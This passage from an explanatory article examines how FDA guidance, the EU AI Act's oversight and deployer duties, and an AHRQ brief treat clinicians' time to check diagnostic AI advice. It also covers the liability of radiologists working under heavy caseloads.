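A bigger limitation is that the rule covers urgent decisions but not heavy caseloads. In the kidney-failure example, the FDA says that the use is not time-critical and that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. But a kidney specialist with ten minutes for each patient may well skip the program's explanation if it takes four minutes to read. The program would still be exempt, because its status depends on how the company intends people to use it.

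The FDA can consider a program a device even when clinicians have time to review its advice. It describes one that suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram, based on her records and the radiologist's report. The clinician has time to assess the studies behind the advice, but the FDA considers the program a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it used or which factors most influenced its recommendation.

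The 2026 guidance also recommends that companies seeking the exemption for their software put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid information overload. That could make checks faster for a busy physician. The guidance adds that some companies may need to test whether clinicians can use the information as intended, but it doesn't tell them to test this under time pressure.

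### What the EU asks of companies and hospitals

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk AI between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

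They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is modest, because a physician can know about automation bias and still have no time to check a scan. In the trial described in the previous section, wrong advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and "necessary support" to carry it out. It sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or staffing level for medical AI, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources for oversight.

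Time could still become part of these duties in two ways. A regulator or court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to check the AI's output. Or a provider could specify a minimum reading time in its instructions, which the hospital would then have to follow. Article 14 allows providers to identify measures of this kind for deployers to carry out. But a company that markets its tool as saving time has little reason to write such an instruction.

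The law does require extra staff time for one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for scans in which an AI finds no cancer.

### A requirement that may not arrive

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Team-NB, an association of organisations that assess medical devices, confirms that medical devices remain in this group.

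The delay could last longer for tools already in use. A tool that was on the market before August 2028 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A public hospital would therefore need to know whether it counts as a public authority under the Act.

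The same regulation softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 still separately requires that people who oversee high-risk AI have the necessary training.

Article 14 might never apply directly to most diagnostic AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on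 the revision of the device laws.

Even if medical devices keep their current classification under the AI Act, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where device law protects patients equally well. The amended Act also provides for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify whether "necessary support" includes time.

### Responsibility without time

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, links over-reliance to workload more directly than either set of rules. In a brief on AI in healthcare, AHRQ warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, but that clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing the AI's output less carefully.

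The brief describes the clinician who reviews the AI's output as the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. The brief is advisory, so it doesn't require hospitals to reduce caseloads.

One objection to relying on a "physician in the loop", who reviews the AI's advice and makes the final decision, is that the physician is responsible for catching errors but may not have time to find them. It would be misleading to call a physician with only a few seconds to check the advice a dependable safeguard.

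Azeem Alam, the London radiologist whose colleagues stopped using a lung nodule tool, made a similar complaint about liability. EMJ reports that everyone on his panel agreed that the responsible radiologist is ultimately liable for a mistake. But Alam said liability often doesn't account for the workflow problems that led to it.

A good reply to the objection is that tools have to be usable at the speed of care. A patient with a stroke can't wait while a physician reads about how a model works, and refusing to use advice that nobody has time to check can also cause harm. In the breathing-tube study, for example, clinicians with AI recognised far more of the dangerously high tubes. A legal minimum reading time could also lengthen queues. According to Alam, Britain is short of almost 2,000 consultant radiologists, and 500,000 scans a year wait more than 28 days for a report.

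However, this reply only justifies using the tool quickly, not treating a quick glance as an independent review. If a hospital expects physicians to act on advice faster than they can check it, patients' safety depends mostly on the tool's accuracy, on testing it with hurried users, and on monitoring its mistakes. The company and the hospital control most of these things, so holding the physician solely responsible is hard to defend.

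### How jurors may judge a missed finding

A radiologist's risk of losing a malpractice case may depend on whether they read the scan before seeing the AI's feedback. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), described in EMJ, mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist if he or she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if he or she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's feedback.

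This is a relative increase, and EMJ doesn't give the underlying percentages. It could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 50% to 75%. The jurors were also judging a hypothetical case, so the result doesn't show how often radiologists would lose real lawsuits.

If real jurors react the same way, radiologists have a legal reason to read every flagged scan twice. If each second reading took 30 seconds, a radiologist with 60 flagged scans in a shift would need an extra half hour, which a full list may not allow. A radiologist too busy to read twice would then be at greater legal risk, even if the hospital set the workload.

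A second reading also doesn't guarantee a better decision, because radiologists may be reluctant to change an answer they have already recorded, as the veterinary radiologists were. A radiologist could therefore follow the procedure jurors prefer and still miss the bleed.

The scenario covers only a radiologist who rejected a correct warning. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, which is usually less harmful than a missed brain bleed and probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability could therefore make a hurried radiologist order another test rather than dismiss a doubtful warning.
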